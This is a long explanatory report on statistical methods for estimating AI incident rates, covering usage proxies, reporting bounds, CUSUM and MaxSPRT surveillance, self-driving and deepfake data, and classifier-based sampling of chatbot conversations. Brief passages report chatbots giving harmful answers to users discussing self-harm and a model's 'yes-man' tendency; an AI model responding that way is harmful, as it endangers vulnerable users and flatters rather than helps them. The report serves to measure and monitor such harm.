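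Mengesha and colleagues ask, among other questions, how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffer data breaches because of AI-enabled cyberattacks. The AI Incident Database had one match in the first 12-month period and two in the second, below the paper's minimum of three per period. In Verizon's annual survey of breaches, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the same periods, while those at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. In both periods, more than two-thirds of the breaches were at firms whose size Verizon did not know. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the fall at large firms reflects changes in which organisations gave Verizon data.

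No source separates breaches that involved AI from those that did not. Exposure is also hard to estimate, because it should include failed and undetected attacks. Mengesha and colleagues put the number of large financial firms at 1,500 to 2,500, but this figure counts possible targets rather than attacks. They therefore do not give a classification, though they judge that AI-enabled attacks have probably increased.

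For investment scams that use deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices), the denominator is hard to choose. An earlier version of the paper used the number of US adults whom scammers could reach online, about 249 million. That number was stable while scam losses grew, so the result was "escalating". The current version counts scam attempts instead. Security companies report very fast growth in deepfake attempts, including a 1,300% increase at contact centres from 2024 to 2025, but these figures don't measure investment scams. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than the number of victims, which would be "mitigating", but they leave the trend unclassified.

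Harm can legitimately be measured per attempt or per resident, but the two rates can move in opposite directions. If scammers make ten times as many attempts and catch five times as many people, the success rate per attempt halves while each resident becomes five times as likely to lose money. A bank testing its warnings may want the rate per attempt, but a government deciding how much to spend on protecting the public needs the rate per resident.

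### Which proxies to use

Most estimates of AI use have to rely on proxies, and each kind leaves something out.

| Proxy | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' user figures | People active in a week or month | How often and for what each person uses the system |
| Surveys | People who recall using AI for a given purpose | Number of conversations, product version |
| Web traffic | Visits to a website | Use through mobile apps and other companies' products |
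| Downloads | Copies of a model or program | Whether anyone runs the copy, and how much |
| Sales | Paying customers | Free users |
| Adoption | Organisations that have the system | How heavily they use it |

Surveys are often the best public source on why people use a chatbot. The health research organisation KFF found in March 2026 that one in six US adults had used AI for information or advice about their mental health or emotional wellbeing in the previous year, according to KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share was 28%. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. These surveys cover different ages and ask different questions, so the difference between their results does not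 show a trend. One in six US adults is roughly 43 million people, but only some of them will have discussed suicide with AI.

User figures are easier to find but often not comparable. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that OpenAI reports weekly users, whereas its competitors report monthly users. Google's Gemini app has about a billion monthly users. In an average week, it could have anywhere from about 230 million users, if each person used it only once a month, to a billion, if everyone used it every week. ChatGPT had just over a billion weekly users at the end of August 2026, so Gemini's share of their combined weekly users could be anywhere from about 19% to 50%. If a third of self-harm reports about the two products concerned Gemini, an analyst could not tell which product had more reports per weekly user.

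Sales and use can grow at different rates. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 100 million paying customers in total, an increase of about 70%. Weekly users grew by about a third, from 900 million to 1.2 billion. If incidents had risen by 50% over the same period, incidents per weekly user would have risen by about 12%, while incidents per paying customer would have fallen by about 12%.

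Adoption can lag even further behind use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure to wrongful arrest through facial recognition by extrapolating the share of US jurisdictions whose police use the technology. Their estimated share rises only from 25% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, yet police searches on one commercial service doubled over about the same period. An analyst who measured exposure by adoption would mistake much of the growth in use for an increase in risk per search.

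When people can download and run a system themselves, even the developer may not know how much they use it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the spread of deepfake software from GitHub stars, which are bookmarks on a code-sharing website, and gives older stars less weight. Stars indicate interest but don't measure use, since one person who stars a project might make thousands of deepfakes and another none.

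To estimate a trend, an analyst needs a proxy that grows in proportion to use. To estimate a level, the analyst also needs to know how many conversations each unit of the proxy represents. In either case, the rate is worth calculating with at least two proxies that have different weaknesses. If they disagree about the direction, as weekly users and paying customers do in the example above, the analyst should report both results.

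### Bounds when the reporting probability is unknown

Even perfect usage figures would leave the reporting probability unknown. An analyst can still work out which levels of harm are compatible with the evidence:

true incidents = recorded incidents ÷ reporting probability

If Chatbot A has 30 recorded self-harm incidents and the reporting probability is between 1% and 20%, there were between 150 and 3,000 incidents. This range is wide but more informative than the raw count or a single guess.

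Mengesha and colleagues apply this reasoning to investment scams. Surveys conducted between 2005 and 2017 suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. In 2025 the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment scams of a type it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying those complaints by 20 gives roughly 1.24 million victims.

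That number needs a range around it. The FBI received about 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025, but only about 4,400 mentioned AI. If 4.8% of victims complain, these figures correspond to about 1.5 million and 92,000 victims. People who lose their savings may also complain more often than victims of small frauds. If 20% of them complained, the lower figure would drop to 22,000. The plausible range is then 22,000 to 1.5 million, and even the lower end assumes that the complainants who mentioned AI were right about it.

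Not knowing the reporting probability matters less for estimating a trend, provided the probability stays constant. Multiplying both years' complaints by 20 doesn't alter the percentage change between them. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust trends more than levels, but they acknowledge that news cycles, new reporting rules and database expansions often change the reporting probability.

An analyst comparing products can calculate how much reporting rates would have to differ to explain the result. Chatbot C has three times as many self-harm reports per user as the others. If its incidents are between half and twice as likely to be reported as theirs, the true ratio is between 1.5 and 6. If the estimate of its users relative to theirs could also be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the range widens to between 1 and 9. The analyst can publish this range and let readers judge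 whether such large errors are likely.

Comparing two sources can also help estimate how many incidents neither recorded, a method that epidemiologists call capture-recapture. If one database lists 40 incidents, another lists 30, and 12 appear in both, the second database contains 30% of the first one's incidents. If it contains the same share of all incidents, the total is 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100. This works only if the databases collect incidents independently. Two databases that both draw on news coverage tend to list the same incidents. The estimate is then too low and is better treated as a rough minimum.

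The lower bound from incident databases can be so low that it hardly constrains the estimate. The six individual self-harm cases from 2025 compare with an estimated 4 million harmful conversations, or one recorded case per 670,000 conversations. The two figures measure different things, since a bad response does not necessarily lead to an injury, but the gap is so large that the recorded cases would also be compatible with an estimate a hundred times lower.

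### Better usage figures

Companies have begun to publish more about usage, but they choose what to include. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents aggregate data on how often people use free and paid individual ChatGPT plans, what kinds of tasks they use them for and how use is growing in different regions. The data leave out business accounts and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. Mills Rodrigo attributes much of the public's ignorance about AI and mental health to deliberate opacity by large technology companies.

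*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies the main themes of these US laws on companion chatbots as telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing false claims about licensed professional services. Publishing the number of users or conversations is not among them.

From 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicide and self-harm, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). Referrals could serve as a proxy for the number of users at risk, but a referral happens only if the software recognises the danger. Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, argue that language models often recognise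 explicit statements about self-harm but miss subtler ones. If an operator improved its detection from 50% to 75% of at-risk users, referrals would rise by half with no change in the number at risk. To interpret the figures, an analyst would need the total number of conversations and an estimate of how many at-risk users the software misses.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a targeted disclosure requirement for police use of facial recognition, because the number of searches by state and local police is largely unknown. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard requirements for monitoring AI incidents and propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. The template would be more useful for estimating incident rates if developers also had to report monthly usage for each product version, using the same definition of an active user.

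If developers object that exact usage figures are commercially sensitive, regulators could publish ranges instead. In the invented example, knowing that Chatbot A had between 5% and 10% of all users was enough to establish that its users reported self-harm at least three times as often as other users.

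## Detecting a rise in incidents over time

With an estimate of usage, an analyst can work out how many incidents to expect in a month if a product has become neither safer nor more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot's developer expects four self-harm incidents a month and records nine. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of nine or more is about 2%. But a developer who checks every month has twelve chances a year to be misled:

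chance of at least one false alarm in a year = 1 − 0.9786¹² = about 23%

The expected count matters even more. If usage has grown by half, the developer should expect six incidents a month, and chance alone will produce nine or more about 15% of the time, or once every six or seven months.

Real incidents also tend to cluster, as when one news story prompts other people to come forward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham et al.) found that the variance in monthly counts of deepfake incidents was 1.85 times what a Poisson model predicts. With that much variance, the chance of seeing nine or more incidents when four are expected rises from 2% to about 7%.

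### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long used statistical methods to tell real changes from random variation, and these methods now appear in proposals for monitoring AI, such as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). The simplest is the Shewhart control chart, which plots each month's count against limits usually set three standard deviations above and below the average. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so if four incidents are expected in a month, the upper limit is 4 + 3 × 2 = 10, and 11 or more would raise an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is then about 0.3% a month and 3% a year. If expected incidents rise to six because usage has grown, the limit rises to about 13.

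A control chart is slow to detect small increases because it judges each month separately. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adds up the excess from month to month:

new total = previous total + this month's count − 5, or zero if the result is negative

The reference value, 5, is about halfway between the normal rate of four and the rate of six that the analyst wants to detect. In this example, a total of 10 or more triggers an alarm. Monthly counts of 5, 7, 6, 8, 7, 6 and 7 give running totals of 0, 2, 3, 6, 8, 9 and 11, so the alarm comes in the seventh month, although no single month's count was unusually high.

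| True average per month | Average wait with control chart | Average wait with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | about 350 months | about 400 months |
| 6 | 23 months | about 10 months |
| 12 | 1.5 months | 2 months |

Both methods produce a false alarm about once every 30 years, but CUSUM detects the smaller rise in less than half the time the other method takes. A third method, the exponentially weighted moving average, also combines information across months but gives recent months more weight.

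Most proposals for AI apply these methods to a system's performance rather than to incidents. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that used CUSUM to look for gradual changes in the audio recordings given to AI models that detect COVID-19. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI "judge" that grades another system's output. If disagreement crosses a threshold, staff should review both the judge and the system, because either may have changed.

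### The sequential test used for vaccines

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, checks health records for possible vaccine injuries every week. So many checks would produce frequent false alarms if each had its own 5% error rate. The project therefore uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole surveillance period to 5%. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. If *c* is the number of events so far and *μ* the number expected so far, and *c* is larger than *μ*, then:

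test statistic = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

The statistic measures how much better the data fit an increased risk than no increase. An alarm occurs when the statistic reaches a threshold, which depends on the planned length of surveillance, measured in expected events. For surveillance up to 50 expected events, roughly a year in the chatbot example, the threshold is 3.82. Nine incidents when four were expected give (4 − 9) + 9 × ln(2.25) = 2.30, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

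| Time since start | Expected incidents | Incidents needed for an alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 24 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 48 | 69 | 1.4 |

According to Kulldorff and Silva's calculations, this test almost always detects a doubling of risk, on average after about nine expected events, or a little over two months here. It has an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, on average after about 20 expected events, or five months. They recommend requiring at least three to six events before any alarm, because otherwise a single incident in about the first 90 minutes would trigger one in this example.

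The test assumes that the expected count is correct. If the chatbot's usage grew by half before monitoring began and the developer didn't notice, the data would look the same as if risk had risen by 50%. The chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to 80%.

False signals are a practical problem even with good medical records. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines among 9.2 million people. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy, and investigation showed that the other nine were spurious. The causes included chance, imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. In an early trial described in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its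 gentler replacement, contrary to expectations from earlier studies. Recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved.

Results were better in a test on drugs whose risks were already known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* reports that MaxSPRT found the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls. The researchers knew how many people took each drug because they had data on about eight million insured people, but few analysts of AI incidents have comparable data.

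MaxSPRT also counts from the start of surveillance, which suits a new vaccine better than software that changes. Suppose the chatbot has exactly the expected 48 incidents in its first year, and then an update doubles the rate. The first year's data would dilute the increase, so MaxSPRT would take about seven months to raise an alarm. CUSUM would take about four, because its total can't fall below zero however long the good period lasts. A developer who uses MaxSPRT should therefore restart it with each major version.

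### Incidents that arrive late

Recent months nearly always look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. The usual correction, called nowcasting, divides the recorded count by the share of incidents that normally arrive within the time that has passed. If 40% of incidents reach the database by the end of the month they happen, four recorded incidents suggest a true total of about ten. The correction also magnifies random variation in the count. A count of four is compatible with an underlying average of about 1 to 10, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 26.

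Reporting delays vary greatly between types of incident. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. For deepfake incidents since 2021, they found a median delay of one day, and 97.7% of reports arrived within four months. They corrected the last four months of the deepfake series for late reporting, but never multiplied a month's count by more than five.

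Reporting delays can also change over time. Many deepfake incidents from before 2019 came to light only years later. Using those delays to correct recent counts would greatly inflate them, but a correction based only on quick reports would miss cases like the alleged TruDi stroke of May 2023, which entered the AI Incident Database in 2026.

An alternative is to wait until the data are more complete. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for near-real-time vaccine monitoring and found that some did this, while others adjusted for delay. Waiting is safer when a false alarm would have serious consequences, but more people may be harmed in the meantime.

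Records can also shrink after an alarm, for example when editors merge duplicates. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example in which a third of adverse events should fall within a risk period after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. The chance that the first four events all fall within it is 1.2%, which is low enough for an alarm. If one of the four is later found to have happened outside the period, the chance of at least three falling within it is 11%, and the alarm should not have occurred. The paper proposes setting stricter thresholds in advance that allow for a stated number of such corrections. In the chatbot example, an alarm at 11 incidents would disappear if two were duplicates.

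Correcting for reporting delays cannot account for changes in what people report. The robotaxi company Waymo (2025) points out in the release notes to its crash data that the US road safety regulator changed its crash-reporting rules for automated vehicles in June 2025. Changes in press coverage come with no such notice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing changes that affect the AI Incident Database: growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. It suggests that the second effect is much larger, in which case a flat count of reports could hide a rise in incidents.

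### News stories against mandatory collision reports

Researchers can rarely check a news-based series against a better one. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies that test them in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025.

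The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The two series were only weakly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Shifting the database by two months to allow for slow coverage raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The paper states that its comparison covered 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Some of its percentages match 85 months, so either the dates or the calculation is wrong. The error makes little difference to the correlation. With 74 months, the 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.34, so a strong relationship is unlikely with either count.

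Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on those of an epidemic. The phases range from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", and depend on how high the count is and whether it is rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would give 9.7%:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

The database and the DMV series agreed on the phase barely more often than expected by chance, but part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, which automatically puts those months in the first phase, and the DMV series had no months in that phase. The phases matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months.

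The phases also depend heavily on the analyst's threshold for high risk, which the paper sets at 0.3 standard deviations above the average. The paper reports that 10% of months were in the worst phase, "endemic and unmitigated", but its own sensitivity test gives 10% only for thresholds of 0.5 or higher, and 30% for lower ones. The data are so sparse that a month with a single incident is almost 0.5 standard deviations above average.

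To find when the trend changed, the researchers used an algorithm called PELT, which divides a series into periods with different averages and penalises each extra division. It found five change points in the DMV series and three in the database. Two of them, February 2021 and November 2024, appeared in both, but this may be a coincidence. All the change points fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month. If so, there were only 14 possible dates, and three chosen at random would include at least two of the DMV's five about 27% of the time.

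The clearest example of news reports giving a false trend comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports to the DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the AI Incident Database showed an increase over the following months because press coverage surged.

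The two sources record different things, so these results don't prove that the database is useless. The DMV requires reports of minor bumps, whereas journalists write about deaths, injuries and strange behaviour. The database also covers places outside California and includes incidents with Teslas that a human driver was supposed to supervise. A fairer test would compare the database only with DMV collisions that injured someone.

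From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with available mileage data, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count stayed roughly flat and the rate per mile fell. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents are due to growth in driving rather than growing danger. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change or a moderate rise. The rate also includes incidents from several states but miles only from California.

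### Deepfakes and the test of stability

No agency collects exposure data for deepfakes as the DMV does for self-driving cars, so Abraham and colleagues used the weighted GitHub stars of eight deepfake projects as a proxy. They analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their model predicts the number of incidents each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time. They call the difference between the recorded and predicted numbers "excess risk" and use PELT, a change-point algorithm, to find lasting changes in it.

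Excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, so the paper concludes that deepfake harm has become endemic. It links the change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But its appendix describes Roop as the tool behind a surge in 2023, which is too late to explain a change in March 2022.

They defend the result mainly by showing that it holds under different settings. They changed how quickly old stars lose weight, how much random variation the model allows and how strongly PELT penalises extra divisions, and the split between a quiet early period and a riskier later one remained. The date of the change was less stable, moving between September 2021 and February 2022 in one set of runs. When PELT divided the series into five periods instead of three, the last one, from February 2025, had the most incidents (13.2 a month) but almost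 average excess risk, because the number of stars had also grown. The six-phase rules label that period "rare and mitigated".

Getting similar results under different settings suggests that they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of setting. The data could still be faulty, because every version uses the same news-based incidents and the same stars. If journalists became more interested in deepfakes in 2022 in a way that Google searches don't capture, the jump would appear at every setting. The self-driving results also showed a similar pattern of crisis and recovery across the tested settings, yet they hardly matched the DMV's record.

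The best-fitting value for random variation left too little unexplained variation for PELT to analyze, so the researchers used a value that fitted the data less well. They found the same split with both values.

The paper's claims about policy are weaker still. It credits TikTok's August 2020 rules with a significant fall in excess risk and finds no such effect for the EU AI Act. But the database recorded only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in late 2020, so the three months before TikTok's change and the three months after it would each typically contain about one incident.

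### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such model should decide on its own which phase a harm is in. They propose that expert panels declare the phase, using the model's results as one input, much as health agencies declared phases of the COVID-19 pandemic from incomplete data. Experts know things that incident counts leave out, such as which company runs a robotaxi fleet and whether a regulator could stop it, or that face-swapping software cannot be recalled because thousands of people have already copied it.

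They also argue that the public will hear such declarations anyway. A blog post for the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale.

To show what a panel could do, the researchers interpreted the self-driving incidents themselves, without the DMV data. They set aside the Tesla cases, focused on California and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's departure in 2023. Collisions in the DMV data were highest while both companies were operating.

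This reading is sensible, but it is a weak test because no independent panel took part and the researchers already knew how the DMV series had developed. Their reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mostly follow the number of miles driven. A panel that made this assumption could notice a new fleet but would probably miss a faulty software update. A better test would be to have experts who had not seen the DMV data record their judgements, and then compare those judgements with the data.

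### Crashes per mile at Waymo

Waymo publishes both its crashes and its miles, so its crash rate can be calculated. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

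The comparison depends on several assumptions about human drivers. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, while an estimated 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, so the company raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference would be 74%. The human figure excludes motorways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, but it doesn't account for the time of day. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with existing traffic, not with a sober person in a new car. Analysts have raised another limit, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of these points seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

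Waymo's headline rate combines all software versions since the service began, so it doesn't show whether the cars are becoming safer or more dangerous. Older figures on the same page allow a rough check. In the first 71.1 million miles, an airbag deployed in 34 crashes, or 0.48 per million miles. In the roughly 200 million miles since then, an airbag has deployed in about 45 crashes, or 0.22 per million miles. The rate fell by about half (95% interval 27% to 70%), although the mix of cities also changed.

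With data like these, a real increase would also show up quickly. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At its average crash rate, that means about 11 injury crashes a month. If the rate rose by half, MaxSPRT with the earlier settings would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and detection would take less than two months on average. The analyst would need to restart the test with each software release and keep the expected rate up to date.

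### TruDi before and after the AI upgrade

The TruDi reports have a clear starting point but no denominator. Reports rose from eight before the AI upgrade to at least 100 after it, or from about 0.2 to 2 a month. If the earlier rate is the baseline and reports arrived evenly at the later rate, MaxSPRT would have raised an alarm by the third or fourth report, within two months of the upgrade.

The monthly rate of reports rose about ninefold, but the baseline rests on only eight reports, so the 95% interval is wide, from 4.5 to 19. If the risk per operation stayed the same, the number of operations multiplied by the chance of reporting a problem must have grown at least 4.5 times. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, could use its sales records to check how much the number of operations grew.

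The most serious cases also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Reuters reports that, according to the two lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations that ended in strokes. The injuries could therefore share a cause other than the software, such as the surgeon's technique or choice of patients, but a Poisson test would treat them as unrelated.

Outsiders without usage figures could still compare TruDi with other sinus navigation systems that had no AI upgrade in 2021. If FDA reports about those systems also rose ninefold, a general change in reporting or in the number of operations would be the more likely explanation. If those reports stayed flat, there would be more reason to suspect TruDi, although rapid growth in its sales could still explain the difference.

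## Measuring harm from a developer's own usage data

Integra's sales records might show how many operations used TruDi, but not what happened in each one. A chatbot's developer is usually better placed, because its servers handle every conversation and often keep a record. The developer can draw a random sample, count the conversations in which something went wrong and divide by the sample size. The counts of incidents and exposure then come from the same source, and the result doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

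### From a sample to a rate

The developer first has to choose a unit to count, such as users or conversations. Suppose 1,000 people have ten conversations each in a week, and two of them mention suicidal plans in one conversation each. That is 0.2% of users but 0.02% of conversations.

The sample also has to be random. Sidhu and colleagues describe how developers screen traffic with layers of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Fast classifiers check messages as they arrive, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and others periodically check aggregated logs. Flagged conversations give a poor estimate of the rate because they exclude everything the fast classifiers missed. The sample must also be large when the event is rare. If 0.15% of conversations involve suicidal planning, a sample of 1 million contains about 1,500 of them, enough to measure the share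 to within about 5%. A sample of 10,000 contains about 15, and chance alone could make that 8 or 23.

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a classifier does most of the sorting. Besides its sensitivity, the developer needs to know its specificity, which is the share of irrelevant conversations it correctly leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, it would sort the million conversations like this:

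| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No suicidal planning | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| Total | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.23% of conversations, and only 57% of the flags are correct. It is wrong about just one irrelevant conversation in 1,000, but there are more than 600 of those for every relevant one. If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

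true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%

The numerator subtracts the expected false alarms, and the division corrects for missed cases. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate only slightly. If the sensitivity were really 80%, the same flags would imply a true share of 0.17%. But if the specificity were 99.8% instead of 99.9%, the true share would be only 0.04%.

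Measuring specificity that precisely requires reading many conversations. If human reviewers read 10,000 irrelevant conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged ten, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.21%.

Reviewers can get a better estimate by checking a sample of the flags. If they read 500 randomly chosen flags and find 57% correct, correctly flagged cases make up about 0.135% of all conversations, give or take 0.01 percentage points. They also need to read some unflagged conversations to find cases the classifier missed. Two missed cases in 10,000 would add 0.02 percentage points, for a total of about 0.155% and a plausible range of 0.13% to 0.22%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the missed cases, and the developer can reduce it by checking more of the conversations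 that the classifier almost flagged, then weighting the results to match their share of traffic.

Measuring a rate of harm also requires judging whether the chatbot responded badly, and reviewers can get this wrong. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses about mental health were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The uncorrected flagged share also understates relative changes in the true share. If the true share of suicidal conversations doubled to 0.30%, the flagged share would rise from 0.23% to 0.37%, an increase of only 57%. Replacing the classifier can also change the flagged share when the true share has stayed the same. A developer that has kept an old sample can run the new classifier on it to see how much of the difference remains.

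### OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning

OpenAI's figures from October 2025, which have already served as an exposure estimate, are the best-known result of this kind of measurement.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

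For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows also overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

OpenAI obtained the figures by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign of distress, having outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measuring how often the signs appeared in real traffic. It says its detection system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If a sign appears in 0.01% of messages, only about 8% of flags would be correct at the error rates in the example above.

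False alarms also accumulate when a developer counts users instead of conversations, because each conversation gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. At a specificity of 99.9% per conversation, about 1% of users who have ten conversations a week would be falsely flagged each week, far more than the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's system must therefore be much more specific than the one in the example, or the company must have removed false alarms afterwards. It did not say which, and it did not publish the system's error rates, the sample size or a margin of error. It called the figures initial estimates that might change materially.

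More seriously, the figures do not include how often ChatGPT gave these people a bad answer. OpenAI estimates that it cut such answers about self-harm by 65%, but it gave no starting level, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Because the actual rate was not available, Mengesha and colleagues had to use test results in their cross-industry estimate.

OpenAI does not appear to have updated its 0.15% figure from 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, describes new tests that simulate long conversations but gives no new share of users at risk. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still multiplied 900 million weekly users by the 2025 share to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The same calculation with December's 1.2 billion weekly users gives 1.8 million, but this assumes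 the share has stayed the same even though the users and the models have changed.

Most of the later numbers come from tests. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI released some real usage data in October 2026, in its first report on teenagers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. For harm that builds up slowly, the size of that group is more useful than the daily average in the headline.

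The closest comparable figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed 1.5 million consumer interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The first figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, so sampling error is only about 6% either way and matters much less than the definitions and classifier errors. The second figure is about twice OpenAI's 0.15%, but it doesn't show that Claude's users are more vulnerable, because it counts conversations rather than users and covers much more than suicidal planning.

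### Clio and its successors

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm that someone has defined. In December 2024 Anthropic described *Clio*, a system for finding other kinds without having staff read users' conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first answers questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. The software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups from broad subjects to narrow ones.

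To protect privacy, Anthropic instructs the models to leave out personal details, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could analyse that many every day for about $18,000 a year.

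Clio is useful for signal detection because it can reveal patterns that are invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, and banned them. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the flags from its safety classifiers. A group of harmful conversations with few flags shows where a classifier is missing cases. Finding missed cases this way takes less work than reading thousands of random conversations.

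Other developers have built similar tools, and Anthropic has renamed its own tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only grouped results, and Anthropic could not block findings for being inconvenient. But the answers depend on how a researcher words a question, and mistakes are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

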